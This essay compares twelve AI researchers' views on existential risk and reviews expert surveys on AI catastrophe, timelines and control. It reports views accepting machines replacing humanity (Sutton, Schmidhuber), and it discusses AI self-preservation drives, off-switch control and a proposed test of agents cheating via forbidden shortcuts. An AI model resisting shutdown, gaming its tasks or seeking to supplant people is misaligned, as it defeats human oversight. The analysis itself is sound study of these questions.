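Bengio shows no willingness to see machines replace people. In November 2024 he told CNBC that some people would be happy to see machines replace humanity, and that this fringe could have a lot of power. He has often said that concern for his children and grandson changed his mind about AI risk. In 2025 he and Eric Elmoznino warned in the journal Science that if people came to believe AI was conscious, they might grant it a right to survive, which would make it harder to shut down.

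The machines Russell proposes would value their own existence only as a means of satisfying human preferences. He would also see a loss in a future where machines looked after people well. *Human Compatible* warns that people who leave machines to run their civilisation may stop learning how to run it themselves. That is a problem for Hinton's proposal that machines care for people as a mother cares for her baby, because the people, unlike a baby, would never grow up and take over.

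| Researcher | Could machines replace people as the most powerful beings? | Would that be acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Inevitable, perhaps with enhanced people | Yes, preferably by consent |
| Schmidhuber | Yes | Yes |
| Hinton | Quite possibly | Only if they care about people more than themselves |
| Christiano | Yes, perhaps soon | Possibly, but aligned AI is better |
| Bengio | Yes, unless people prevent it | No |
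| Russell | Yes, unless people prevent it | No |
| LeCun | No, people will set their goals | Doesn't rely on this |
| Ng | Sees no realistic route | Doesn't rely on this |
| Mitchell | Doubts it | Doesn't rely on this |

Amodei, Hassabis and Marcus have not made machine succession part of their public arguments, and all three treat a loss of human control as something to prevent.

LeCun, Ng and Mitchell are calm because they don't expect machines to replace people, and none of their main arguments depends on replacement being harmless. LeCun would hard-wire submission to humans into his machines, which Sutton would probably regard as a kind of slavery. LeCun and Sutton oppose many of the same restrictions on AI, but each would dislike the future the other wants.

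The belief that succession is acceptable therefore helps explain only Sutton's and Schmidhuber's positions, and it doesn't fully explain either. BetaKit reported that Sutton has also called AI doomers "out of line" and their concerns "overblown", which is a judgement about the danger as well as about values. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he told an audience in Singapore that AI will cooperate if it grows up in a world where cooperation makes sense. Schmidhuber expects the machines to go elsewhere. If either man expected the machines to stay and treat people cruelly, his values alone would give him little reason to remain calm.

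## Which belief best separates the positions?

Sutton is calm partly because he would accept machine successors and partly because he expects them to cooperate with people. Most of the twelve have similarly mixed reasons, so it is hard to see which belief matters most. One way to find out is to test each belief alone, for example by trying to guess from only a researcher's timeline whether that researcher thinks the danger is serious and wants limits on AI.

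In this table, "high" always marks the answer that should make a person more worried. The high answers are that machines will surpass people within about ten years, that nobody yet knows how to align them, that the people in charge can't be trusted, and that replacement would be a great loss. "Middle" covers partial or vaguer answers, and an asterisk marks a doubtful reading. A stated risk counts as serious if the person puts the chance of some kind of catastrophe at 10% or more, or says something equivalent in words. Binding limits are rules that could delay or stop the most capable models, not rules about particular uses.

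| Researcher | Machines soon | Alignment hard | Distrust | Replacement a loss | Serious risk? | Binding limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | High | High | High | Middle | Yes | Yes |
| Bengio | High | High | High | High | Yes | Yes |
| Russell | Middle* | High | High | High | Yes* | Yes |
| Christiano | High | High | Middle* | Middle | Yes | Yes |
| Amodei | High | Middle | Middle | High* | Yes | Yes |
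| Hassabis | High | Middle | Middle | High* | Yes* | Yes |
| LeCun | Middle* | Low | High | High* | No | No |
| Ng | Low | Low | Middle* | Unknown | No | No |
| Mitchell | Unknown | Low* | Middle* | Unknown | No | No* |
| Marcus | Low | High* | High | High* | No | Yes |
| Sutton | Middle* | High* | High* | Low | No* | No |
| Schmidhuber | Middle* | Unknown | Unknown | Low | No* | No |

### The doubtful cells

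Of the 48 readings of beliefs, 15 are doubtful and another 5 are unknown. Some of the stated risks are also uncertain. Russell's image of Russian roulette would imply a 17% risk, one bullet in six chambers, but he has never attached a number to it and probably didn't mean it literally. There is a better reason to record him as "yes". AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* quotes an April 2023 lecture in which he said that on the current approach people "will eventually lose control over the machines".

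Hassabis described himself in 2018 as "in the middle" on existential risk, according to the same collection of quotations. He later signed the statement on extinction, and in July 2026 he wrote that advances were outpacing understanding of the technology. That is closer to "yes" than "no", but it doesn't include a figure, so his cell would be blank if one were required.

Even Amodei, who used to give figures, has become reluctant to do so. According to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, he told CNN in September 2026 that the risk was very low if the industry took the right path and possibly higher than the usual estimates if it took the wrong one. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes someone as saying that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling". If the figures were never precise, reducing them to a yes or no loses less information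 than it seems to.

Sutton and Schmidhuber are harder to classify. Existential risk includes a permanent loss of human control over the future, and Sutton thinks other beings will inevitably become more powerful than humans. By that definition, he might belong at the top of the list. His row has a "no" because he doesn't describe this future as a catastrophe and has called other people's fears overblown.

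Christiano's distrust is hard to rate because he has joined the board of the organisation that oversees OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

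Mitchell has given no date for superhuman machines. In the 2023 Toronto debate she rejected any existential risk in the foreseeable future, which would fit a long timeline. But it would be circular to infer her timeline from her lack of worry and then use that timeline to explain her lack of worry.

### What the contrast pairs add

Hinton and LeCun both distrust AI companies. According to TVN24's *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy*, LeCun advises people not to listen to chief executives, because they have an interest in stressing how powerful their products are. The two men are one step apart on timelines and two steps apart on alignment, and they disagree about both the risk and what to do about it.

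Beliefs about how hard alignment is seem to matter more. LeCun is trying to build machines that could eventually surpass people, but he expects them to obey, so he isn't afraid of them. AI Impacts records that in March 2023 he wrote that the size of the alignment problem had been "ridiculously overblown". Values can't explain his disagreement with Hinton, who is more willing than LeCun to let machines take charge but is also more alarmed.

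LeCun and Sutton both doubt that language models lead to human-level intelligence, and both oppose central control of research. They disagree about whether people will set machines' goals, and about whether people should. This disagreement doesn't show in their positions, because both dismiss alarm about existential risk and oppose limits.

LeCun's remedy depends on people being able to control superhuman machines, and Sutton's doesn't. If somebody proved that such control is impossible, LeCun would lose his main reason for calm and have to reconsider his remedy, but Sutton could keep his.

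**Hinton and Sutton** are closer in their forecasts. Both expect more intelligent beings to gain power, perhaps within ten years, but Hinton wants those beings to put people first and Sutton wants them free to follow their own goals. Their disagreement is the best evidence that values matter, since their forecasts are similar.

Hinton and Sutton also differ on central control. Hinton wants a regulator that can stop a company from releasing a model, while Sutton considers that sort of authority dangerous in itself. LeCun opposes similar restrictions without sharing Sutton's values, so Sutton might have opposed them whatever he thought about succession.

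LeCun and Marcus agree that language models won't lead to AGI, and both have a low opinion of the companies selling them. Both are annoyed by talk of extinction, but for opposite reasons. LeCun told Forlini that warning people AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Marcus (2026) complained in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that every such warning brings in billions more from investors.

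In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus signed it, while LeCun said it smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism", as AI Impacts records. They differ on alignment and on what regulation would do. LeCun worries more about regulatory capture than extinction, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*.

Marcus puts the risk of doom at 3%, but he still wants the government to approve powerful models before their release. He is worried about harms that AI already causes and about the power of OpenAI and Anthropic, so his case for regulation doesn't depend on extinction. He wrote that enabling those two companies might prove to be one of the worst things humanity has ever done.

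**Bengio and Amodei** have the same entries in both columns of outcomes, although Bengio is asking researchers to leave companies like the one Amodei runs. They have given similar estimates of risk and expect powerful AI soon. Amodei is somewhat more hopeful about alignment, but he also worries more than Bengio does about what happens if careful people don't build the technology.

Amodei held this view before Anthropic existed. According to AI Impacts, he said in 2017 that he would be very worried about civilisation's survival if nobody built AI for 100 or 200 years. In 2026 he told CNN that going too slowly would put the wrong people in charge and make disaster more likely. So he sees danger both in AI and in delaying it, and an estimate of the risk from AI covers only the first.

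This is because he thinks the alternatives are worse, not because he trusts the people in charge. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it was deeply unclear whether society's political and technological systems were mature enough to handle such power. He also told CNN that he was uneasy about a few private companies controlling it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

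The two men also seem to have disagreed about the pause proposed in a 2023 letter, which Bengio signed. AI Impacts lists Amodei as a signer too, but on a page marked as an early draft that may contain errors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that he did not sign, which is probably right because Amodei has since written that a pause made little sense in 2023.

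### Sorting the twelve by one belief

The pairs leave several explanations open, so this section tests each belief on all twelve people. A simple rule predicts that anyone above a cutoff on the belief will state a serious risk and that everyone else will not. The cutoff is either just above or just below "middle", whichever gives fewer errors. A person whose belief is unknown counts as an error because the rule can't place them. The same method then predicts who wants binding limits.

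Six of the twelve researchers say there is a serious risk and six do not, so guessing the same answer for everyone would be wrong six times. Seven want binding limits, so always guessing "yes" would be wrong five times.

| Belief used alone | Errors on risk | Range after recoding | Errors on remedy | Range after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines soon | 2 | 0–4 | 3 | 1–5 |
| Alignment hard | 3 | 3–4 | 2 | 2–3 |
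| Replacement a loss | 4 | 4–6 | 3 | 3–6 |
| Distrust | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Always the commoner answer | 6 | — | 5 | — |

Beliefs about when superhuman machines will arrive best predict how much existential risk researchers say there is. The exceptions are Russell, who is worried but doesn't expect such machines especially soon, and Mitchell, whose timeline is unknown. Beliefs about alignment best predict which remedy researchers favor, and the only exceptions are Sutton and Schmidhuber.

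Marcus is the only reason that timelines better predict the risk estimates while views of alignment better predict the remedies. He is the only person in the table whose two outcomes differ, because he states a low risk but wants binding limits. His long timeline correctly predicts only his estimate, and his view of alignment correctly predicts only his remedy. Across both outcomes, each belief gives five wrong predictions.

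Distrust predicts support for binding limits no better than guessing. None of the twelve researchers has a low level of distrust, so the rule predicts "yes" for everyone it can classify. Distrust may still matter to other disagreements, such as the one between Bengio and Amodei over who should build AI, which a yes-or-no question about binding limits doesn't capture.

### Would other readings change the ranking?

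The ranges in the table come from replacing each doubtful or unknown reading with a plausible alternative, one at a time and in every combination. For timelines, the alternatives are "high" for Russell and Sutton, "low" for LeCun and Mitchell, and "unknown" for Schmidhuber, whose forecast is old. For alignment, they are "middle" for Marcus, "unknown" for Mitchell and Sutton, and "high" for Schmidhuber, who expects advanced machines to follow their own interests.

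The other two beliefs concern replacement and distrust. On replacement, any doubtful reading becomes "unknown", while Ng's and Mitchell's ratings become "high", as most people's presumably would be. On distrust, Sutton's rating becomes "unknown" and the others' ratings become "high".

Changing how a single cell is coded can change which belief comes first. If Mitchell's timeline is coded as long, timelines make three errors over both outcomes, compared with five for alignment. If Sutton is coded as expecting superhuman machines soon, which his range of 5 to 20 years allows, timelines make seven errors and fall behind alignment. Alignment's error count changes by at most one on either outcome, and distrust stays at six and five errors under every coding.

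The classification of some researchers is also debatable. Sutton and Schmidhuber expect machines to become more powerful than people, which could count as stating a serious risk. If it does, beliefs about timelines and beliefs about alignment each give two errors when used to predict positions on risk. Guessing "yes" for everyone gives four errors, and using beliefs about replacement gives six. Beliefs about replacement had seemed useful only because Sutton and Schmidhuber, who both welcome succession by machines, were classified as "no".

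A fairer approach may be to set those two aside, since a question about danger assumes that the person asked would mind the outcome. This leaves ten people:

| Belief used alone, ten people | Errors on risk | Errors on remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Machines soon | 2 | 3 |
| Alignment hard | 1 | 0 |
| Replacement a loss | 4 | 3 |
| Distrust | 4 | 3 |
| Always the commoner answer | 4 | 3 |

Among these ten, belief about alignment clearly separates the positions best. It correctly predicts every remedy and every position on risk except Marcus's. Belief about timelines would predict equally well only if Mitchell were moved to "low" and either Russell were moved to "high" or LeCun to "low".

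This suggests combining two beliefs. The combined rule predicts that someone wants binding limits if they think alignment is at least fairly hard and would regard replacement as at least a partial loss, so a "low" on either belief rules them out. It predicts all twelve remedies correctly and makes one error on risk. It also resembles the earlier formula, in which concern is the risk multiplied by the loss. But the rule was easy to find after seeing that Sutton and Schmidhuber were the exceptions, so its success on the same twelve people is weak evidence for it.

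### How easily could chance do this?

A rule that predicted each person by tossing a fair coin would sometimes look impressive. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets of right and wrong answers for twelve people. In 66 of them exactly ten answers are right, in 12 of them eleven are, and in one all twelve are. So:

Chance of at least 10 right = (66 + 12 + 1) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 1.9%

Timelines reached ten on stated risk, and alignment reached ten on the remedy. A single result like that would be hard to put down to luck. But four beliefs and two outcomes give eight tries, and if they were independent:

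Chance of at least one such success = 1 − (1 − 0.019)⁸ ≈ 14%

The chance rises from 14% to about 27% if we count sixteen tries, since "middle" could be grouped with either end for each belief. But the two outcomes are the same for eleven of the twelve people, so predicting both adds little to predicting one, and four independent tries would give about 7%. Although the tries overlap too much for any of these figures to be exact, they show that the best scores in the table are not strong evidence on their own.

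A real test would also need a random sample of researchers. These twelve are well known and have varied opinions, so the group includes people with strong and unusual views, such as Sutton, and leaves out the many researchers who are mildly concerned and have never given an interview about it. A belief may separate people at the extremes very well but explain little about where those in between stand.

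The twelve also did not form their opinions separately. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have worked on neural networks in the same circle for decades. Christiano and Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety together in 2016 (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). If two people share a view because one persuaded the other, they provide less evidence than two independent cases.

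The researchers' fame can also bias the ratings. Anyone who reads LeCun's remarks on alignment already knows that he isn't worried, which can influence whether they rate a vague remark "low" or "middle". A better method would be to remove the names and the statements about risk from the quotations, then ask several people to rate each belief separately.

### Is the alignment belief just the risk estimate again?

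Alignment has a further advantage that may not be deserved. In the earlier formula, suppose everyone put the chance that superhuman machines arrive at 0.9 and the chance that people fail to contain them at 0.4. Then:

R = 0.9 × P(U given M) × 0.4 = 0.36 × P(U given M)

The risk would be at least 10% exactly when a person put the chance of unintended goals at 28% or more. Sorting people by their belief about alignment would then be the same as sorting them by stated risk, so its success would not explain why they disagree.

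Timelines are in the formula too, but they are easier to ask about separately. A person can say when they expect machines to do all human thinking work without saying whether it would be dangerous, and events can prove them wrong. Questions about alignment tend to turn into questions about disaster. Christiano, for example, wrote in his statement on joining the board that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, which is both a belief about alignment and most of a risk estimate.

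The same thing happens with distrust if its meaning is narrowed. In the table, it means doubting that companies and governments will behave responsibly, and LeCun doubts this strongly. If it meant doubting that they will prevent a takeover, LeCun, Ng and Mitchell would all be "low", and distrust would make three errors on risk and two on the remedy, the same as alignment. It would improve only because the narrower belief is closer to the positions it is meant to explain.

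So it matters where the evidence for each alignment cell comes from. LeCun has published a design for controllable machines, and Russell has worked out when a machine would not disable its off switch. A person could assess this work without knowing how worried either man is. The evidence for Ng's and Mitchell's views on alignment comes mostly from arguments about whether AI could wipe people out, and their position on that question is what the belief is supposed to explain.

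Without Ng and Mitchell, ten people remain, including Sutton and Schmidhuber. Always guessing the more common answer gives four errors on risk and three on the remedy. Guessing from views on alignment gives three and two, but LeCun, the only one of the ten who thinks alignment is easy, accounts for all of that improvement. Guessing from timelines gives one error on risk and two on the remedy.

Still, the alignment belief can't simply restate the risk estimate, because Marcus and Sutton seem to think alignment is hard without stating a high risk. Sutton doesn't count the result as a disaster. Marcus accepted in the September essay that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he had never seen a careful account of how a hostile superintelligence would then kill every human. He thought the people who predict it underrate humanity and know very little about war.

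None of the four beliefs quite captures this point, which concerns how much a very intelligent enemy could do against eight billion people who are spread across the world and fighting back. It belongs to the last factor in the formula, the chance that people fail to contain the machines, but it doesn't depend on whether companies are honest or governments competent. Hinton gives the opposite answer. In his BBC interview, he said that AI could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people" and could also design viruses, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

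Marcus's objection is also stronger against extinction than against takeover. A machine that controlled what people depend on might need to kill very few of them to run the world. His 3% for doom therefore isn't necessarily his estimate of the chance that people lose power for good.

### Tools or agents?

LeCun and Hinton may disagree about alignment because they have different ideas of what an advanced AI is. According to TVN24, LeCun says this technological revolution is not qualitatively different from earlier ones, and that AI is just another set of tools to make people more efficient. He imagines a workplace where everybody is a boss with AI systems working for them. Hinton told the BBC that people have "never created beings that may soon be smarter than us".

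A tool has no goals of its own, so any danger comes from its design or from whoever uses it. People who think of AI as a tool therefore naturally expect ordinary engineering to keep it safe. An agent has goals and will try new ways to reach them when its old methods fail, so removing one opportunity for harm may only lead it to look for another. That is why people who think of AI as an agent want to know what its goals are.

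Responses to the July attack on Hugging Face show how much this matters. Most of the facts were public, but LeCun talked to Forlini about "leaky and horribly designed" test environments, while Amodei wrote about a "fanatically devoted collective" of agents.

Bengio worries most about systems that act rather than only answer, according to International Business Times. His Scientist AI is an attempt to build a system that stays a tool. In 2018, Hassabis spoke of technology as a tool, saying that it is neutral and that people decide how to use it. By July 2026, he was calling for robust safeguards to keep control of increasingly agentic systems that improve themselves.

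However, the distinction between tool and agent sorts the twelve no better than the beliefs already in the table. Suppose LeCun, Ng and Marcus see advanced AI mainly as a tool, Mitchell's view is unknown, and the other eight see it as an agent. A rule that predicted alarm only from those who see AI as an agent would make three errors on risk (Mitchell, Sutton and Schmidhuber) and four on the remedy (the same three and Marcus). Sutton and Schmidhuber also show that a person can expect machines to have their own goals without being frightened.

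LeCun is also hard to classify. The objective-driven machine he wants to build would plan its own actions, which makes it an agent by any ordinary definition. Classifying him on the agent side raises the errors to four and five, and the rule then predicts positions on the remedy no better than guessing.

LeCun calls such a machine a tool because he expects people to set its objectives and keep them fixed. The question of whether a machine will pursue goals over long periods has therefore been mixed up with the question of whether those goals will stay the ones people gave it. LeCun and Sutton would both say yes to the first question, but only LeCun would say yes to the second. The second is the alignment problem, so the circularity returns.

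Researchers could avoid some of it by asking for predictions about specific experiments. For example, they could give agents a task with a forbidden shortcut, block the shortcut, and record whether the agents do the task properly or look for another way to cheat, then repeat the test with more capable models. LeCun's view suggests that better barriers and clearer objectives should soon end the cheating, while Christiano's suggests that more capable agents will keep finding new ways to cheat as long as training rewards the score. Each of the twelve could write down a forecast beforehand, without mentioning extinction.

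## Do surveys of other researchers show the same pattern?

Surveys of less famous researchers also link worry about AI to doubts about controlling it. But they can't show whether worry is linked more strongly to those doubts than to timelines, and they provide little data on trust or on whether researchers think replacement would be a loss.

### Tools and agents

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closest to asking about the beliefs compared here. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The rest included PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme. The programme also funded the survey and supplied most of its safety researchers.

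Field used Claude to extract objections from 42 interviews in which AI researchers responded to arguments about existential risk, then turned the main objections into nine survey statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The answers tended to fall into two groups. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that we can always turn them off and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. People who expected AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls the first view "AI as a controllable tool" and the second "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

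The two views may be ends of a scale rather than separate camps. Field's diagram links two answers if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25² ≈ 0.06). A continuous range of opinion could produce the same links. The tool view also includes the belief that the risks are overstated. That belief is itself a position on risk, so it can't explain why someone holds that position.

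### Safety researchers and academics

This table compares the average ratings of safety researchers and academics. The last column divides each gap by the statement's standard deviation, a measure of how much all the answers varied, because a one-point gap means more when most people give similar answers. For the off switch, the result is (2.93 − 1.29) ÷ 1.32 ≈ 1.24.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Gap in standard deviations |
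|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.43 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.24 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.01 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 0.99 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 0.85 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 4.71 | 3.95 | 0.67 |
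| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.49 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.35 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 0.13 |

Apart from the statement about risk itself, the groups differ most on the statement about the off switch, followed by the two about AGI. This resembles the result for the twelve researchers, where beliefs about alignment and timelines were the two most useful for explaining their positions on risk.

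But very few safety researchers took part. They made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and perhaps only seven of them rated the statements, because all nine of their averages are whole numbers of sevenths. If there were seven, one person who switched from 1 to 5 would move the group's average by 0.57. Compared with roughly 74 academics, the margin of error on each gap, in standard deviations, is about:

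1.96 × √(1/7 + 1/74) ≈ 0.8

The bottom four gaps in the table could therefore easily be due to chance. The gaps for the off switch and timelines are probably real, but they are too similar to show which belief matters more. Also, most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, so they may have learned their views from the same people.

Academics and safety researchers differ only slightly on whether AI systems will develop a drive for self-preservation. About half of all respondents expected such drives to emerge, so many ordinary AI researchers accept something like Russell's argument about the coffee robot. The two groups differ much more on whether people could turn the machine off anyway. Similarly, the superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises thought alignment was hard but expected people to contain the damage.

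Whether researchers agree that AGI is too far away to worry about is an imperfect measure of their timelines, because their answer also depends on when they think worrying should start. Russell would disagree with the statement even if he expected AGI in 2069.

Field also asked when people should build AGI. Respondents who said "soon" gave the off-switch statement an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who said "never". That gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, nearly as large as the one between academics and safety researchers. In this survey, too, confidence in control goes with opposition to delay.

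The statement about AI welfare hardly correlated with the others, and 57% of respondents agreed with it. Field writes that support was similar across professions, but the averages in the table suggest that safety researchers agreed more strongly. The statement is only indirectly related to whether replacement would be a loss. Someone can want to protect machines from cruelty, as they would animals, without wanting them in charge. A belief in AI welfare removes one objection to machine successors, that nobody would be there to enjoy the future, but leaves the others.

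### Are the sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing alignment research. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better. Another figure there implies that 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least that many had heard of it. The gap in knowledge is real but smaller than the abstract suggests.

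Familiarity with instrumental convergence only weakly predicts concern about AI risk. Its correlation with the belief that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Even this link may exist because people who are already worried read more about the risks.

A much larger survey of AI authors suggests otherwise. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents in 2023 who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of human extinction or something similar, the same as the whole sample.

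Field tested the idea more directly by randomly assigning people to read one of four short texts. Three were an essay by Russell on alignment, a general warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a dramatic scenario of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, used as the baseline, was a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

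Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no clear effect and no clear difference between the texts. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for knowing a subject. In any case, unfamiliarity can't explain LeCun's position, because he has debated these arguments with Russell for years.

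### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, gave people a much better chance to change their minds. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and generalist forecasters had disagreed widely about the main risks to humanity. In April and May 2023, the institute ran a follow-up called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why.

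The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* had 22 participants. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group, who were all specialists, and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters.

The participants looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best questions was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would close about 5% of the gap on average, or 1 percentage point out of 20. Even a clear answer in 2030 would leave 70 years in which the catastrophe could still happen.

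Neither group moved far towards the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information or of exposure to other views could not explain the disagreement, since the participants had plenty of both. That conclusion is tentative because there were only 22 participants, but it fits the weak results of Field's reading experiment.

The two groups came much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The worried group put the chance of AI severely harming humanity at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this as evidence that some sceptics also take the danger seriously. The question covered major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so the longer period may not be the only reason for the narrower gap. But many of the sceptics seem more doubtful that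 disaster will come this century than that it could ever come.

### How much difference does faster progress make?

The institute later tested the effect of timelines more directly by asking experts to forecast disaster in two different futures. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The outcome was a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. These are the median experts' answers from May and June 2026, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

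| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Since the same panel answered both questions, differences in temperament or profession can't explain why the risk by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid future. Even so, a factor of five is much smaller than the factor of 167 between the two groups in 2023. By the logarithm method:

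log 5 ÷ log 167 ≈ 0.70 ÷ 2.22 ≈ 31%

If every sceptic in 2023 had expected the slow future and every worried expert had expected the rapid one, timelines would account for about a third of their disagreement. This comparison is rough because the panels were different and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is not necessarily existential.

The experts' written reasons also suggest that timelines matter partly because they affect how much time institutions have to respond. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before a much larger one could happen.

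In another round, reported in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, assuming it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

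Those dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039. The typical expert on the panel therefore expects AGI much later than Hinton, Amodei or Hassabis does.

But the panel may underestimate the pace of AI progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most, while experts underestimated it less. Company heads mostly overestimated it a little. These results are a reason to give the sceptics' dates less weight, but they don't show that the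 sceptics were wrong about the danger.

### What thousands of AI authors expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that about 10% of those invited replied and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses.

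Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year difference shows how much a timeline can depend on the wording of the question.

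The median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the 2024 survey. The mean rose less, from about 16% to 18%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so a median can stay the same for years and then double. The expected timeline also shortened between the two surveys, but that may not be why the median rose. Between 2016 and 2023, the expected date moved 14 years earlier, while the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same in both years, according to AI Impacts.

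Answers like these depend heavily on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same question from people who had come to an event on AI risk at Harvard. Their mean estimate before it began was about 50%. To avoid attracting only worried researchers, AI Impacts writes to every author it can find and doesn't mention risk in the invitation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 2,778 responses to the 2023 survey. Portfolio noted that the newest sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, who now publish less. If those researchers share their employers' short timelines, the survey's forecast dates are too late for the profession as a whole.

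The writer Richard Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. The other half fall between those figures, so the answers don't split neatly into two camps. Few of the twelve famous researchers hold views in that middle range.

The survey also confirms that researchers can see a serious risk without preferring a slower pace of development. About 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, but only 34% said a slower pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Another 34% chose a faster pace. Even if everyone who chose a slower pace put the risk at 10% or more, at least 17% of respondents saw that much risk and did not choose a slower pace.

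In a smaller, more recent poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers in the first nine days of October 2026, a few weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 16% wanted a temporary halt. These results can't be compared directly with the 2024 ones because the sample and the question differed.

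Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported that 52% of respondents in the same poll thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 22% thought it already existed. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. At least 16 of the 103 respondents must have both expected AGI to need a breakthrough and found this risk plausible, so researchers who doubt current methods don't always dismiss near-term risk.

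### Trust and replacement

Most of these surveys measured timelines in some form, and Field asked about control. None included a direct question about how much respondents trusted AI companies or governments. The closest evidence is on misuse, from the 2024 survey, in which roughly 70% of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, compared with 46% who were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. LeCun could easily share the first concern while rejecting the second.

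The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Someone who agreed with this forecast of government action might expect the restriction to prevent a disaster or, like Ng, to protect large companies from competition.

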